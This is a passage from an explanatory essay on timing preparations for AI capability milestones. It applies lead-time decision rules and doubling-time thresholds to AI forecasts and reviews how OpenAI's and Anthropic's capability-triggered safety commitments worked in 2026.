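| 0% | $2.00 |
| 4% | $1.50 |
| 10% | $1.33 |
| 18% | $1.25 |

A planner who thinks the milestone could arrive in any year should therefore wait for much less evidence than one who has unlimited time.

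This model leaves out construction time, and a long construction time can remove the reason to wait. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) studied a company, such as an electric utility, that has to build enough capacity to meet uncertain demand. If building takes one year, more uncertainty makes it best to wait longer. If building takes eight years, more uncertainty has little effect on the best starting date and can even make it slightly earlier. A company that waited for clear evidence of a shortage would be short of capacity for the eight years it took to build more.

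Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found a similar result in another model. Uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick, but if construction is slow enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and only a larger amount discourages it.

Waiting makes sense only if useful information will arrive early enough to leave time to prepare before the milestone.

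### A rule for lead times

The lead time, L, is how long a preparation takes to complete. Let F(L) be the probability that the milestone arrives within that time. If the preparation is useful only when it is ready before the milestone, it is worth starting if

**(1 − F(L)) × benefit > cost**

It is better to start now than after a delay of d if

**(F(L + d) − F(L)) × benefit > money saved by waiting**

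The bracketed term in the second formula is the chance that the milestone arrives after the project would be ready if started now, but before it would be ready if delayed. Waiting saves interest, and it saves the whole cost if news during the delay shows that the project isn't worth starting.

For example, a government in January 2026 might consider building a secure centre for testing AI models, which would cost $100 million and take three years to build. The centre would be worth $500 million if it opened before AI matched top human experts, and nothing if it opened later. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave a 28% chance that AI would reach that level within three years, which leaves a 72% chance that the centre would open in time. Its expected benefit is therefore 72% of $500 million, or $360 million, so it is well worth building.

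To decide whether to wait a year, the government needs to know the chance that the milestone arrives during 2029. Kokotajlo gave 35% to the four years from January 2029, or about 9% a year if spread evenly. A year's delay therefore loses about $44 million of expected benefit. Waiting saves some interest, and it saves the full $100 million if the milestone arrives during the first year, which Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance. At 5% interest, the expected saving is about $14 million in total, so the government should start now unless it has at least a 41% chance of learning within the year that the centre isn't worth starting.

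With a longer lead time, the project needs a larger benefit to be worth starting at all.

| Lead time from January 2026 | Chance that the milestone arrives first | Benefit needed per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28% | $1.39 |
| 7 years | 63% | $2.70 |
| 11 years | 76% | $4.17 |

Delay costs the most when a project would finish around the time the milestone is most likely to arrive, so a longer lead time doesn't always make a project more urgent. If the centre took seven years to build, a year's delay would lose only about $16 million, barely more than it would save, because Kokotajlo gave much less probability to the years after January 2033.

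The government should also repeat the calculation when forecasts change. If it now expects the milestone in 2028, a centre that takes three years to build will probably open too late. It may do better with a smaller one in an existing building, even if that would have been the worse choice in January.

### Commitments tied to capability

Planners can tie an action to a measured capability instead of a forecast date. An AI company might promise to restrict access to any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both agree to this, because the promise requires little of the company until the model exists. Even if both are wrong about the date, the restriction will still apply when the model arrives.

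The company still needs time to prepare its safeguards, so it has to start before its models reach the threshold. If the capability grows exponentially, the level at which to start is

**starting level = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

The table applies this to a threshold of one working month (167 hours) on METR's time horizon.

| Lead time | Starting level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 207 days |
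|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 91 hours |
| 1 year | 21 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 years | 20 minutes | 4.3 hours |

At four months per doubling, a company that needs three years to prepare has to start when its models have a horizon of 20 minutes and still seem far from the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed that level in February 2025. The starting level for a three-year project also differs 13-fold between the two doubling times, so a company that prepares slowly still depends on a forecast of the growth rate.

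The starting level has to be even lower because measurements arrive late. METR published Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon about a month after the model's release, and a company may use a model internally before releasing it. If results arrive two months late and the horizon doubles every four months, the starting level has to be about 30% lower. Four of the six levels in the table are also above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. A company that relied on measurements above 16 hours could miss the threshold or prepare too early.

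### How capability triggers worked in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability levels, such as High and Critical for cyberattacks. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated a model it was launching as High for the first time. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

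OpenAI could take these steps without forecasting when a model would reach the Critical level. By acting in August on a possibility alone, it also avoided some of the delay of waiting for a firm measurement. But its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. If OpenAI had waited for the High level before starting a safeguard that takes a year to build, the safeguard would have been about five months late. The company also began releasing Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, which left outsiders without early access little time to check whether the safeguards were good enough.

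Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

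This condition is defensible because a company that pauses alone may fall behind without slowing anyone else down. But if every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, even if all of their models had passed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic paused some training later in 2026, so it was still willing to stop in some circumstances, but others can't rely on it to stop when a particular capability appears.

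A company can also keep a trigger and weaken the response. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes an earlier change to the security that Anthropic requires at ASL-3, one of the levels in its policy. Anthropic no longer had to protect a model against theft by employees with access to systems that process its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access.

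A government that plans around a company's promise to pause has to allow for the chance that the company will change it. Suppose the government needs a year to prepare, expects seven months' warning, and counts on a six-month pause. It will be ready with a month to spare if the company pauses, and five months late if the company doesn't.
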